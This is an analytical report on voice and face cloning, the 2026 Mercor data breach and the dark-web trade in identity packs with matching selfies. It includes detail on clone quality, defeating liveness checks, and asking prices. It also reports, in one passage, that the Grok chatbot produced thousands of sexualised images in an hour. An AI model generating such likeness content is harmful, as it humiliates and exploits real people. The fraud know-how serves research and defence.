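# Stolen Faces and Voices: The Trade in Likeness Data and the Duties of Generative AI Providers

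## What does it take to copy a person's face or voice?

Voice cloning and face cloning use generative AI to make speech, pictures or video that people recognise as a particular real person. The press usually calls the results deepfakes. Some tools now need only a few seconds of speech or a single photograph, and the person who supplies the sample may never have met the person in it. Recordings and images that make cloning possible are likeness data, and the person in them is the subject.

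Suppose a woman posts a thirty-second video reviewing a pair of running shoes, and somebody saves it and feeds it to a cloning tool. The woman is the subject, the person who cloned her is the user, and the company or research group that built the tool and offers it is the provider. The tool may run on the provider's servers, or the user may have downloaded it from a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people publish models for others to download. The clone may deceive someone, perhaps a clerk at her bank or her father on the phone, but it can also harm her without deceiving anyone.

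### From clip to clone

The saved video holds a soundtrack and, at twenty-five frames a second, 750 still pictures of her. From the soundtrack, many systems first compute an embedding, a list of (typically) a few hundred numbers that stands for the voice. The network that computes it has gone through training on thousands of speakers, until two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two lists $a$ and $b$, engineers usually take the cosine similarity:

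$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. *Alania-2*, a report on a Turkish speech system (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), counts two recordings as the same speaker when the score is above 0.45. On test recordings from 13 people, this threshold wrongly rejected 0.5% of same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepted 0.45% of different-speaker pairs. Face recognition works the same way, using an embedding computed from a photo.

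A second, much larger model then generates the new speech from the text to be spoken and information that specifies the voice. Qwen (2026), the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its Qwen3-TTS model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. This training teaches the model how people generally pronounce words and shape sentences, so a short sample is enough to supply what distinguishes one speaker.

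*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to give Qwen3-TTS a voice to copy. The user can supply the recording with its transcript, which the model continues in the same voice, or supply the embedding alone. Some image generators also accept a face embedding, along with a written description of the scene.

Instant cloning copies a face or voice at the moment of use and leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on one person's recordings. Most hobbyists do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on file. One general model can then be used to copy any number of people, with a separate file for each.

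### How much material, and how good a copy

Qwen advertises instant voice cloning from three seconds of audio, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives a range of three to ten seconds for current systems. These are minimums. When Saygili and colleagues varied the length, the similarity between clone and subject rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with twenty to thirty. With a full minute, their model got nearly half the characters wrong, so the shoe review is about the ideal length.

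Poor sound quality used to offer some protection against voice copying, and it still does with Alania-2, where moderate background noise made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. But *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on samples deliberately degraded by echo, cheap microphones, dropped data and hands over the microphone, so that it returns clean speech in the same voice. Other providers can do the same, so it would be unwise to rely on poor sound for protection.

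Fine-tuning a voice takes slightly more than instant cloning. Saygili and colleagues use one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training on one data-centre graphics processor, which raises similarity from 0.65 for the instant clone to 0.77. More audio did not help. For one speaker, nearly ten minutes of speech gave a worse match than 78 seconds, and the team suspects that what matters is whether the recordings come from the same session. Both kinds of clone score well above 0.45, so comparing embeddings alone will not tell a clone from its subject.

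Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested voice clones on 1,290 human listeners, playing them pairs of clips and asking whether both came from the same person. A commercial system made the clones from samples of roughly twelve seconds.

| What the listeners compared with a real recording | Judged "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of that person | 69% |
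| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A real recording of somebody else | 26% |

Tang and Groh's 59% for clones is only ten points below their figure for real recordings, because listeners are bad at matching unfamiliar voices even when both are real (in more than three quarters of the trials they could not name the speaker). *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which about 80% of clones passed as the same person. The two experiments used different voices and tasks, so the lower figure does not show that clones have got worse, but Tang and Groh's has the advantage of a baseline.

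Baroudi and colleagues set a harder test, in which listeners heard a real sentence and a clone of it and had to pick the real one. They mistook the Qwen3-TTS clone for the real one in 27% to 36% of rounds, and clones from three earlier open systems in at most 9%. Guessing would give 50%. The exact percentages mean little because there were only three listeners. The listeners noticed that the clones lacked breathing, microphone noise and other people in the background, and that they kept an even pace where real speakers speed up and slow down. Someone who answers a phone call has no genuine version to compare with the clone.

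For still images, one photo is enough for an instant clone. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) describes generators that turn a single face picture and a line of text into new pictures of that person. Fine-tuning needs as few as 20 images, fifteen minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). An expensive home computer can have such a card. The training sets in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) are similar in size, with 25 to 50 images for each invented person.

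The extra pictures make the likeness more consistent. One photo doesn't show what the face looks like from the side or in another light, so the model has to estimate those details. *AnyID* (2026), a video generator, addresses this by accepting several photos and clips of one person and treating one of them as the main reference.

Video has advanced fastest, and the evidence on it is the most mixed. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) gave openly downloadable models the first frame of real clips of people speaking and had them generate the next five seconds. Viewers then judged whether each clip was real or fake. They labelled only 25.2% of the fakes from the most convincing model, LTX 2.3, as fake. They also labelled 24.0% of the real clips as fake, so they could not tell the difference. Across all seven generators, they caught 52.6% of the fakes. Each LTX clip took about three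 minutes to generate on one data-centre processor.

This evidence is limited because the clips were short and silent, the viewers were mostly students at technical universities, and the figure for LTX rests on 107 answers. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found nearly the reverse, with 87 viewers recognising 79% of the clips that a model had animated from an image. But that study used earlier generators and six such clips, which showed film scenes, historical footage and nature. The result of Shykula and colleagues is more relevant to clips of a person talking to a camera.

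Adding sound makes a convincing fake video harder to produce. Meituan's *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a free model that turns one portrait and an audio clip into a talking video. In the company's own test, 770 raters gave its single-speaker videos about 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 for human likeness, in line with leading commercial systems, and experts found mismatches between sound and movement in about 45% of the videos. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, also reports that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to spot than text or audio alone. Even so, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that a model that generates video with its own soundtrack can be made to speak in the voice of a brief sample by adding one small layer and a short round of training.

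### Recording, embedding, clone

The woman with the running shoes has now lost control of several things, and getting one back does not return the others.

The raw recording is the most versatile of the three, because anyone who holds it can compute any embedding from it and clone her with tools released later. An embedding alone is enough for one of the two cloning modes of Qwen3-TTS, even though nobody could recognise her in its list of numbers. Han and colleagues showed that realistic portraits rebuilt from leaked face embeddings often pass other face-recognition systems as the same person. A company that deletes its customers' selfies but keeps the embeddings therefore still holds data that a thief could use. The finished clone, a sound file or a video, is the least versatile because it shows her saying or doing only one thing, but it can keep circulating after every recording of her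 has disappeared.

Fine-tuning adds one more object, the small add-on file that produces clones of her on request. These objects can last for different lengths of time. PatientDesk AI, the company behind Alania-2, never stores speaker embeddings and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, but it keeps the trained voice in service. This policy is fairly careful, though the company can truthfully tell her that it has deleted her recording while still running a model that speaks in her voice.

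### What criminals want it for

Thieves have three main uses for likeness data, and the quality they need differs from one to the next.

One use of a clone is to pass an identity check, where it has to fool software. Many banks and other online services admit new customers by comparing an identity document with a selfie or a live video, and some recognise existing customers by voice. Tang and Groh point out that a bank's voice system would probably accept even clones that human listeners hear as somebody else. For faces, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that a single public photo is enough to run a live face swap on a consumer graphics card. Services respond with liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. They built one that asks for random movements, such as turning the head, and tried it on six volunteers. It missed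 2 of 72 face-swap sessions and turned away 4 of 36 genuine ones. That is decent protection, but a large bank would notice the number of real customers refused.

A copied face or voice can also be used to deceive a person, typically into sending money. Firc and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which a worker transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The clone need not be perfect, because the person on the call is busy and has no reason to check whether the voice is real. Even when asked to judge, participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance at separating AI voices from human ones in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, partly because they mistook real people for machines.

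Knowing a voice may help a listener a little in detecting a clone of it. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had 65 followers of two online personalities listen to an animated character that spoke in a clone of the voice they knew. Many recognised the voice, and many of those also remarked on where it differed from the original. But the study used an older cloning system and did not simulate a distressed phone call, so it does not show that parents would detect a clone of their child's voice.

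The remaining use is to make content, either a sexual fake or an advertisement in which the subject recommends an investment she has never heard of. A false endorsement works only if viewers believe it, but a sexual fake humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows that a computer made it, so better detection does not help her. The volumes are large. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, since updated) cites a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026.

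### Open-weight models

Grok runs on its owner's servers, so its owner can refuse requests, keep records and change the rules at any time. Hawkins and colleagues call such models closed, because the developer controls the channel through which all use passes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on their own computer. No company then checks whether the person being copied agreed, and the user can remove any filter the developer built in. Qwen released Qwen3-TTS this way, under a licence that permits free use and modification. The makers of Alania-2 kept its weights private, so they can still set conditions on its use.

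One might hope that the open models are too weak to matter. For language models and other general systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap behind the best closed models at under a year and shrinking. For faces there may be no gap that a viewer can see. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, people caught between 25% and 46% of the clips that open models had animated from a photo, and between 48% and 77% of the clips from four commercial services. (The commercial services worked from written descriptions only, so the comparison favours the open models.)

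Once the provider is no longer involved, the hosting platform is the last party that can refuse. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the files were advertised for sexual use, which the platforms' terms forbid. A platform can delete such a file from its site, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

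## Are faces, voices and video clips already being stolen and sold?

Someone who has downloaded an open model still needs a recording or picture of the person they want to copy. They can steal one from a company or phone, collect one from a public post, or buy one from the subject. There is reasonably good evidence that criminals trade photographs of faces, usually bundled with a scan of the same person's identity document. The evidence for a trade in voices is much thinner, and the most striking claim about stolen voices comes from a single breach in March 2026.

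### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a San Francisco startup that recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. An AI system interviews the applicants. According to the people now suing Mercor, the company kept video of those interviews along with passport scans, Social Security numbers and bank details, which together would give a thief unusually complete information for impersonating someone.

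The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free code library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services and download millions of times a day. A hacking group called TeamPCP obtained the credentials for publishing new versions. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, reports that the group published two malicious versions, which copied passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them. They were available for about 40 minutes, which was enough to reach thousands of companies because many systems install updates automatically.

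Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the victim does nothing wrong except trust a supplier. LiteLLM may have been a link in a longer chain. TechInformed cites an analysis by the monitoring company Datadog, in which the same operation began on 19 March with Trivy, a security scanner, and moved on to LiteLLM on 24 March. (ComplianceHub.Wiki puts the LiteLLM step on 27 March, but by Mercor's own dates the intruder was already inside by then.)

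Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the attack had hit it. Lapsus$, an older gang known for tricking people out of their logins and then extorting their employers, claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that samples on the gang's leak site included what looked like internal Slack messages and support tickets, and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, but no outsider has established how Lapsus$ got the data. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that Lapsus$ began auctioning the data on dark-web forums. No buyer or price appears in the public accounts.

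What was supposed to be in the four terabytes? The most detailed list comes from the plaintiffs' side. On Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page where one of the law firms suing Mercor looks for further clients, the lawyers cite press reports of three parts:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, such as CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity-verification files, including interview recordings and government documents
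- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

By Nolan's rule of thumb, a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. If the middle item were nearly all interviews, it would hold about 3,000 hours, or four and a half minutes for each of 40,000 people. Saygili and colleagues got their best instant clones from twenty to thirty seconds of speech, so the alleged haul would be more than enough to clone the voice of everyone in it. But this estimate relies on a claim that started with an extortion gang, which had good reason to exaggerate the size of the haul.

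#### What Mercor has confirmed

Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete. It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had found no evidence of fraudulent use. It also said that the effect on its customers' information was very limited and that no employee data was involved.

Mercor was more specific in the letter it sent to those affected, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). It said that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. Massachusetts has published a copy of the letter, but the copy has a gap where the stolen data should be named, presumably because Mercor filled in the details for each recipient. It therefore doesn't show whether voice or video was taken.

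The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), a register of data breaches that affected the state's residents, lists 21,677 people for the Mercor breach, 238 of them in Indiana. The total is about 0.4% of five million, so "very limited subset" is a fair description of the proportion. The breach is also mid-sized for the register, which lists 3.8 million people for the medical-device maker Medtronic.

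It is unclear from the register whether all 21,677 people are in the United States. Indiana has about 2% of the US population but only 1.1% of Mercor's total, possibly because the count includes people abroad or because the workforce is concentrated in a few big cities.

A more serious uncertainty is whom the official figure of 21,677 includes. US states generally require companies to notify people when data such as Social Security numbers, driving-licence numbers or bank details are exposed, and some states add biometric identifiers. A recorded job interview isn't clearly any of these. If the thief took only a contractor's interview, the contractor may have received no letter and may not be included in the figure. The figure could therefore be wrong as a count of stolen voices even if it is right for Social Security numbers.

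"No evidence of fraudulent use" is also less reassuring when recordings leak than when card numbers do. A bank can see purchases made with a stolen card number. If a scammer phones somebody's father with a cloned voice, the family has no way to know whether the sample came from Mercor, Instagram or a voicemail greeting. The two years of credit monitoring that Mercor offered would detect a loan taken out in the contractor's name, but it wouldn't detect a call like this.

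#### The lawsuits

Lawyers filed the first suits the day after Mercor's confirmation. ComplianceHub.Wiki counts five between 1 and 7 April. By 22 April there were at least seven, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. All are proposed class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

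The early Californian cases are about ordinary security measures. Lisa Gill, a plaintiff from Hawaii, alleges that Mercor failed to require a second login step, encrypt sensitive data, restrict who could see it or watch for unusual activity. NaTivia Esson, who worked for Mercor for a year, sent in a tax form with her personal details each time she took on new work.

Heidi White and Kristen Beltran went further in their Texas lawsuit. They also named as defendants the company behind LiteLLM and the startup Delve, which had supplied LiteLLM's security certifications. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates. Mercor was not itself a Delve customer. They also allege that Mercor made contractors run monitoring software that took random screenshots, and that Mercor gave the screenshots and recorded interviews to unnamed AI companies for training.

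The complaint most relevant to likeness data is *Ananthula v. Mercor*, which Hausfeld and another firm filed in California on 21 April. The plaintiffs list recorded AI interviews and facial biometric data among the stolen material. They also object that, before the theft, Mercor ran the recordings through automated scoring and showed clients the results in profiles that the interviewees could not properly see or correct.

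None of this has gone before a jury. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* quotes Mercor's statement to the Journal that "we strongly dispute the speculative claims in these lawsuits". The company was still denying the claims when Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* summarised the cases after the June announcement.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they might not receive much. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payouts ran from $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, 40,000 people would receive at most $200,000 in total from a company valued at $10 billion, although stolen passports and biometric data could raise the total. Losing customers may cost Mercor more. Teiss reports that Meta has stopped working with Mercor after a security review. This seems to conflict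 with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

#### Where the 40,000 voices come from

The most quotable line about the breach is the headline of an Oravys post, *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*. Oravys sells software that checks whether a recording is synthetic, and the post ends by offering Mercor's contractors three free checks.

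The figure of 40,000 predates the claim about voices. It appeared in Gill's complaint of 1 April, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. In the complaint, it referred to people whose personal data, such as names and Social Security numbers, had been exposed in the breach. It was most likely an estimate, because Gill's lawyers filed one day after Mercor confirmed the breach and months before the investigation ended. It is nearly twice the total from Mercor's later notifications.

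Oravys gives a different origin, a "leaked sample index" covering more than 40,000 contractors who had recorded reading passages and gone through verification calls. Hausfeld's lawyers do not mention such an index, though doing so would help their case. The "4TB of voice samples" can't be right in any case, because by the plaintiffs' own breakdown more than a quarter of the stolen data was source code and candidate records, and the rest was video and identity documents.

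Other details in the post are also doubtful. Oravys dates the Lapsus$ posting to 4 April, but Nolan had already described the samples on 2 April. The post also quotes an FBI figure for losses in "calendar year 2026", which hasn't ended yet.

The claim still has some support. Interview recordings include voices, and Oravys's description of the onboarding (a document scan, a selfie, then a few minutes of speech in a quiet room) is plausible for a company that hires people remotely. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* also reported that the stolen data appeared to include face and voice biometrics, though it noted that Mercor had not confirmed the leak's authenticity or scale.

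Mercor has confirmed that someone downloaded personal data from its systems. Two videos that look like interviews have appeared on a criminal leak site. The thief could hold the voices of anywhere from a handful to tens of thousands of people, and no public document establishes how many.

### Phones and identity checkers

Mercor's recordings were a by-product of hiring, but other thieves have targeted faces deliberately. In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, a family of malicious phone apps that it found in Thailand and linked to similar attacks in Vietnam. The criminals posed as government officials in chat messages and persuaded people to install what looked like a pension app. The app then asked victims for a photo of their identity card and a short video of themselves blinking, smiling and turning their head. It also intercepted text messages, but it did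 not break into the phone's own face-unlock data.

Thailand's central bank had told banks in 2023 to require a face check for larger transfers, so criminals who already knew how to steal passwords now needed faces as well. Group-IB believed that they used face-swapping software on the videos to get past the banks' checks from their own phones. The app asked for much the same movements as the liveness check that Firc and colleagues built, presumably so that the videos could be used to pass such checks.

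GoldPickaxe is more than two years old, a long time in this field, but it is still a clearer case of criminals deliberately collecting face video than anything in the Mercor affair.

Identity-verification companies are the obvious target for anyone stealing faces in bulk, because they receive selfies and document scans from the customers of many banks. The confirmed record for 2026 is small. Indiana's register lists a breach at Socure, a US identity-verification company, dated 22 December 2025, with notices sent on 1 April 2026. It affected 35 people in total, one of them in Indiana. The register does not list the kind of data, so there is no reason to assume that selfies were involved. A breach this small may well have been a misdirected file or a single compromised account, and it would be a mistake to present it as the breach the industry fears.

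### Scraping public posts

The woman with the running shoes published her video herself, so a thief can copy it without breaking into anything. Researchers and companies were scraping, or automatically collecting public material in bulk, well before instant cloning existed. VoxCeleb, a dataset that Oxford researchers published in 2017 and 2018, contains more than a million short clips of over 7,000 speakers, all cut from YouTube. Engineers have used it widely to train networks that compute voice embeddings. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of face pictures from social media and other websites to build a search engine that it sells to police.

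Those are large, named projects. People who scrape to clone somebody usually work on a much smaller scale and leave little trace, so the best evidence is indirect. Each of the model variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted needed a set of pictures, and the makers probably got their pictures of little-known Instagram users from Instagram. If so, they have scraped tens of thousands of small collections, none of which would appear in a breach register, because nobody broke into a computer.

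In August 2026, The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported suits against nine technology companies, whose users allege that the companies harvested recordings without consent to train AI models. The alleged harm is different from cloning. A speech model trained on millions of hours of speech doesn't hold a usable copy of each speaker's voice, so somebody who wanted to clone a user's voice would still need a sample. But the training collections contain raw recordings, which would be worth stealing.

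Cloners probably use scraped material more often than stolen files, because scraping is free and easy, though nobody has measured this. A fraudster who wants to imitate a particular executive will take a conference talk from YouTube. In the best-known case, Oravys notes, criminals built the faces and voices for the $25 million video call from public footage. Stolen files matter for a different kind of crime, in which the criminal needs a document that matches the face and doesn't care whose face it is.

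### People who sell their own

iProov, a company that sells face verification to banks and governments, reported in late 2024 that it had found an underground group in Latin America with a large collection of identity documents and matching facial images. Its researchers think the people pictured may have sold them willingly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Biometric Data Farming Operation Uncovered* adds that iProov had notified local police and seen similar operations in Eastern Europe.

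A bank's identity-check software looks for forged documents and for faces that don't match the document. A bought set of ID document and selfie passes both tests because the document is genuine and the face matches it. The bank still has to work out whether the person who supplied the selfie is the person now holding the phone.

iProov gave no number of people or documents, no price and no account of how it knew about the payments. It is also inconsistent about how sure it is. The magazine's summary is that subjects "may" have handed the material over, while iProov's chief scientific officer, Andrew Newell, calls it "the fact that individuals are willingly compromising their identities". Somebody who sends a selfie to a fake employer or lender has handed it over willingly too, in a sense, and from the outside a folder of such selfies would look the same as a folder of purchased ones. So the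 operation probably exists, and the paid subjects are a reasonable guess.

Some companies also buy recordings legally, paying people for them to train AI. Neon, a phone app, attracted the most attention, rising to second place among social apps in Apple's US store in September 2025. TechCrunch reported that Neon paid users 30 cents a minute for calls with other Neon users and up to $30 a day for calls to anyone else, and sold the recordings to AI companies. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of the call unless both people had the app. Within days, TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could retrieve other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and the founder took the service offline.

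Neon's users knew they were selling their voices, but few can have expected to share them with every other user. Mercor's contractors recorded interviews to get work, and the plaintiffs allege that Mercor used those interviews to train AI systems without adequately telling them. If that is true, the contractors supplied training data without being paid for it, and a thief may then have taken the same recordings. Paid collection and theft are connected sources of supply, because each company that buys voices creates another place to steal them from. A company's duty to protect the recordings it stores becomes more important with each purchase.

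### What an identity pack costs

The most specific prices come from AMLTRIX, which maintains an open catalogue of money-laundering techniques. Its researchers looked at 25 widely accessible dark-web markets and forums and noted what sellers asked for identity packs, each made up of a high-resolution document scan, a matching selfie and personal details. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* gives these figures:

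| What the seller offers | Asking price |
|---|---|
| Identity pack, United States | $45–$100 |
| Identity pack, United Kingdom | $30–$35 |
| Identity pack, Australia, Russia or France | $20–$30 |
| Cryptocurrency account that has already passed the identity check | $200–$400 |
| Irish or UK passport | can exceed $2,500, often a scam on other criminals |

A package that can beat a standard identity check costs as little as $30, according to AMLTRIX. A buyer can reuse it to open bank accounts, payment profiles or crypto wallets, and the person in the selfie may not find out until a debt collector calls. Where a service asks for live video, criminals use camera-emulation software, which feeds the app a prepared video in place of the phone's camera footage.

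A verified account costs far more than the pack used to open it. AMLTRIX calls the difference a $270 risk premium and attributes it to how often criminals fail the live check when they try it themselves. The $270 seems to be the middle of the account price range, $300, minus $30 for a pack. With an American pack at $100 and an account at $200, the premium falls to $100. The article's "almost ten times" is therefore the ratio to a cheap pack, and for American identities the ratio could be as low as two. Some of the premium also pays for labour, since an account takes time to open and needs a phone number. Still, it is clear enough that getting past the check costs more than the selfie and scan.

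The study's figures are asking prices, and AMLTRIX doesn't report how many packs were sold, how many listings it counted or when it looked. Its co-founder, Gabrielius Erikas Bilkštys, spoke of the challenge facing banks "in 2025", so the prices are probably at least a year old. AMLTRIX thinks that many of the expensive passport listings are fraudulent, and there is no particular reason to think the sellers of $30 packs are more honest. The researchers don't seem to have bought and tested any packs. The "widely accessible" listings they saw are the cheap, public end of the trade, so the study would miss a gang that sells to regular customers in a private chat group.

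A listing also doesn't show how the seller got the selfie. Bilkštys points to phishing, data breaches and account takeovers. Some sellers may have paid the subjects, as iProov believes. The article also refers to fabricated identities, so some of the faces may not belong to real people.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection. iProov sells face verification, Oravys sells detection of synthetic voices, and Group-IB sells security services. Ben Colman, who wrote on LinkedIn that Mercor "just handed bad actors the keys" to creating deepfakes, runs Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company. The lawyers suing Mercor also have a financial interest in the breach appearing serious, while Mercor has a financial interest in it appearing minor.

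Security vendors may still be right. They see attacks that nobody else sees, and they sometimes publish figures that make the threat look smaller. Entrust, another identity company, found that deepfakes made up 24% of fraudulent attempts on checks that ask for movement but only 5% on simple selfie checks, mainly because there are easier ways to fool a selfie check. But vendors choose what to publish, and they rarely release the data others would need to check it.

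The breach register and the companies' legally required notices are the least self-interested sources, but they are also the least informative about faces and voices because regulators designed them around numbers and documents. Adding a column to the register for the type of data stolen would be more useful for understanding the trade in likeness data than another vendor report.

There is good evidence that selfies are sold packaged with documents. AMLTRIX found this trade across 25 markets, and iProov separately came across it from the supply side. The claim that people sell their own faces to criminals depends on one vendor's interpretation of its findings, and the figure of 40,000 stolen voices comes from a marketing post with demonstrable errors.

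Neither AMLTRIX nor iProov describes a voice clip for sale on its own. AMLTRIX may have overlooked voice recordings, because it was looking for things that defeat identity checks, most of which ask for a face and a document. When criminals do get hold of voices, as they may have in the Mercor files, the recordings come as the audio track of something else the thief wanted, or as one item in a file about a person. A stranger's voice is not much use to a fraudster without a name, a bank or a phone number attached. With those details it could be worth a good deal, and if the plaintiffs are right, Mercor stored all of them in one place.

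## Will likeness be traded the way passwords are?

Criminals have sold stolen passwords for so long that the trade has standard products. Malware on somebody's computer copies the saved passwords into a file called a stealer log, which sells for $5 to $50, according to DeepStrike's *Dark Web Data Prices*. Buyers then use software to try each one on many other websites, because people reuse passwords.

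The evidence so far favours the forecast that nobody will pay for faces and voices they can copy from Instagram, and that the trade will move to things that are hard to get. These include documents with a matching selfie, accounts that have already passed an identity check, and finished clones, although most finished clones turn out to be free. The competing forecast is that faces and voices will become a standard stolen good, as passwords are, and will stay useful for longer because nobody can reset a face.

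### How a face differs from a password

People can change a stolen password in a minute. Trend Micro's *Leaked Today, Exploited for Life*, a summary of the security company's research on social media, warns that criminals could still be using biometric features stolen today ten years from now. That seems plausible for a face, since an adult's passport photo often has to last that long. But organisations that rely on faces or voices can change their policies. If a bank stops accepting voices as proof of identity, every stolen voice becomes useless against that bank, including those of customers who never heard about the theft. The bank's policy doesn't protect a father from a phone call that imitates his daughter's voice.

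Passwords and card numbers lose value quickly because owners reset them and banks cancel cards. An identity pack stays useful for longer. Biometric Update reports that criminals can use one to run mule accounts (accounts that move stolen money) and launder significant sums before anybody notices. But a pack loses value with use. AMLTRIX thinks packs are cheap because thieves steal and resell the same data so often, and each resale makes it more likely that a bank has already seen that face on a fraudulent application. A cloned voice doesn't lose value this way, because each victim hears it for the first time.

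Buyers can also test passwords easily, with a program that tries to log in. The only real test of a selfie is to submit it to an identity check, which takes time and may alert the service. Fraud among criminals makes this worse. Privacy Affairs' *Dark Web Price Index 2020* (2020) found more forum posts warning about scammers than marketplaces, and its prices are unverified because no orders were placed. Buyers who can't tell a good pack from a bad one will pay little for either, which may be part of why packs are cheap. A verified account is much easier to test, because the buyer can log in to it.

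Likeness data is also harder to use in bulk than passwords. One program can try thousands of passwords overnight, but to use a pack of stolen pictures, somebody has to fill in an application and feed the pictures to the bank's app, and somebody has to make each scam call. Of the differences between the two, AI seems most likely to erode this one, since software can already fill in forms and hold a conversation.

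Faces also do not seem to be scarce. Trend Micro found millions of high-quality biometric patterns exposed and searchable on major networks, some belonging to people who had never posted anything and only appeared in other people's posts. Prices suggest that a face adds little to the value of a stolen file. SOCRadar (2026), a threat-monitoring company, puts a scan of an identity document alone at $30 to $60, while the British packs that AMLTRIX found cost $30 to $35 with a selfie included. The two companies looked at different sellers, so the selfie may be worth a few dollars, but a pack would cost clearly more than a scan if matching faces were scarce.

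The permanence forecast is right about the harm to the subject, but a thief can't charge for permanence alone. The password trade has moved away from bare passwords. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth* (2026) describes prices at the low end of the stolen-data market as close to throwaway, while DeepStrike reports a significant premium for session cookies, small files that keep a browser logged in and so let a thief skip both the password and the second login step. The tools for stealing these cookies rent for $120 to $350 a month. If the trade in faces follows the trade in passwords, the expensive item will be access that has already passed the identity check.

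Scraping only reaches people who appear online. For a retired man with no online presence, recordings held by his insurer or doctor may be the only samples that exist. Stolen data about him is scarce, but hardly anybody is looking for it in particular, so any market in data about people like him would probably be small and supplied to order.

### What has happened since 2020

David Hétu, chief science officer of the Canadian security firm Flare Systems, said in Biometric Update's *Selfies for sale* (2020) that "everything is out there", but "between what is possible and what people actually do, there is a huge gap". Flare had found a seller on the ordinary internet offering sets of an ID photo, proof of address and a selfie for $3 each. Hétu said that only goods like drugs, which have dedicated police units, needed the dark web. The seller advised customers to avoid large cryptocurrency exchanges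 such as Coinbase and named two smaller ones with weaker checks. Deepfakes had not reached the criminal mainstream, and as far as Hétu knew, nobody was selling voiceprints.

The part about deepfakes is out of date, given Entrust's figures and the $25 million video call. The part about voiceprints has proved more accurate, because there is still no good evidence that voices are sold on their own, even though cloning a voice has become far easier.

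The older record is too patchy to treat the change from $3 to $30 as a tenfold rise in the price of a selfie. Trend Micro's *Data Dump with Selfies Found in Russian Dark Web Forum* reports one person's documents with a selfie priced at $70 and a whole collection from the same seller at $50,000. Prices vary by seller and quality at least as much as by year.

A clearer change is that criminals have divided up the work. *Dark web sells UK ID packs to bypass bank biometrics* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AMLTRIX found one group steals and compiles the data, another gets accounts through the checks, and buyers use those accounts mainly for laundering. The scraping forecast predicts this division, with the money going to whoever does the difficult part.

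### What the prices imply about identity checks

Suppose a seller buys packs at price $c$, spends $L$ on labour and other costs for each attempt, gets past the check with probability $p$, and sells each finished account for $V$. The average profit per attempt is $pV - c - L$, so the seller breaks even when

$$p=\frac{c+L}{V}$$

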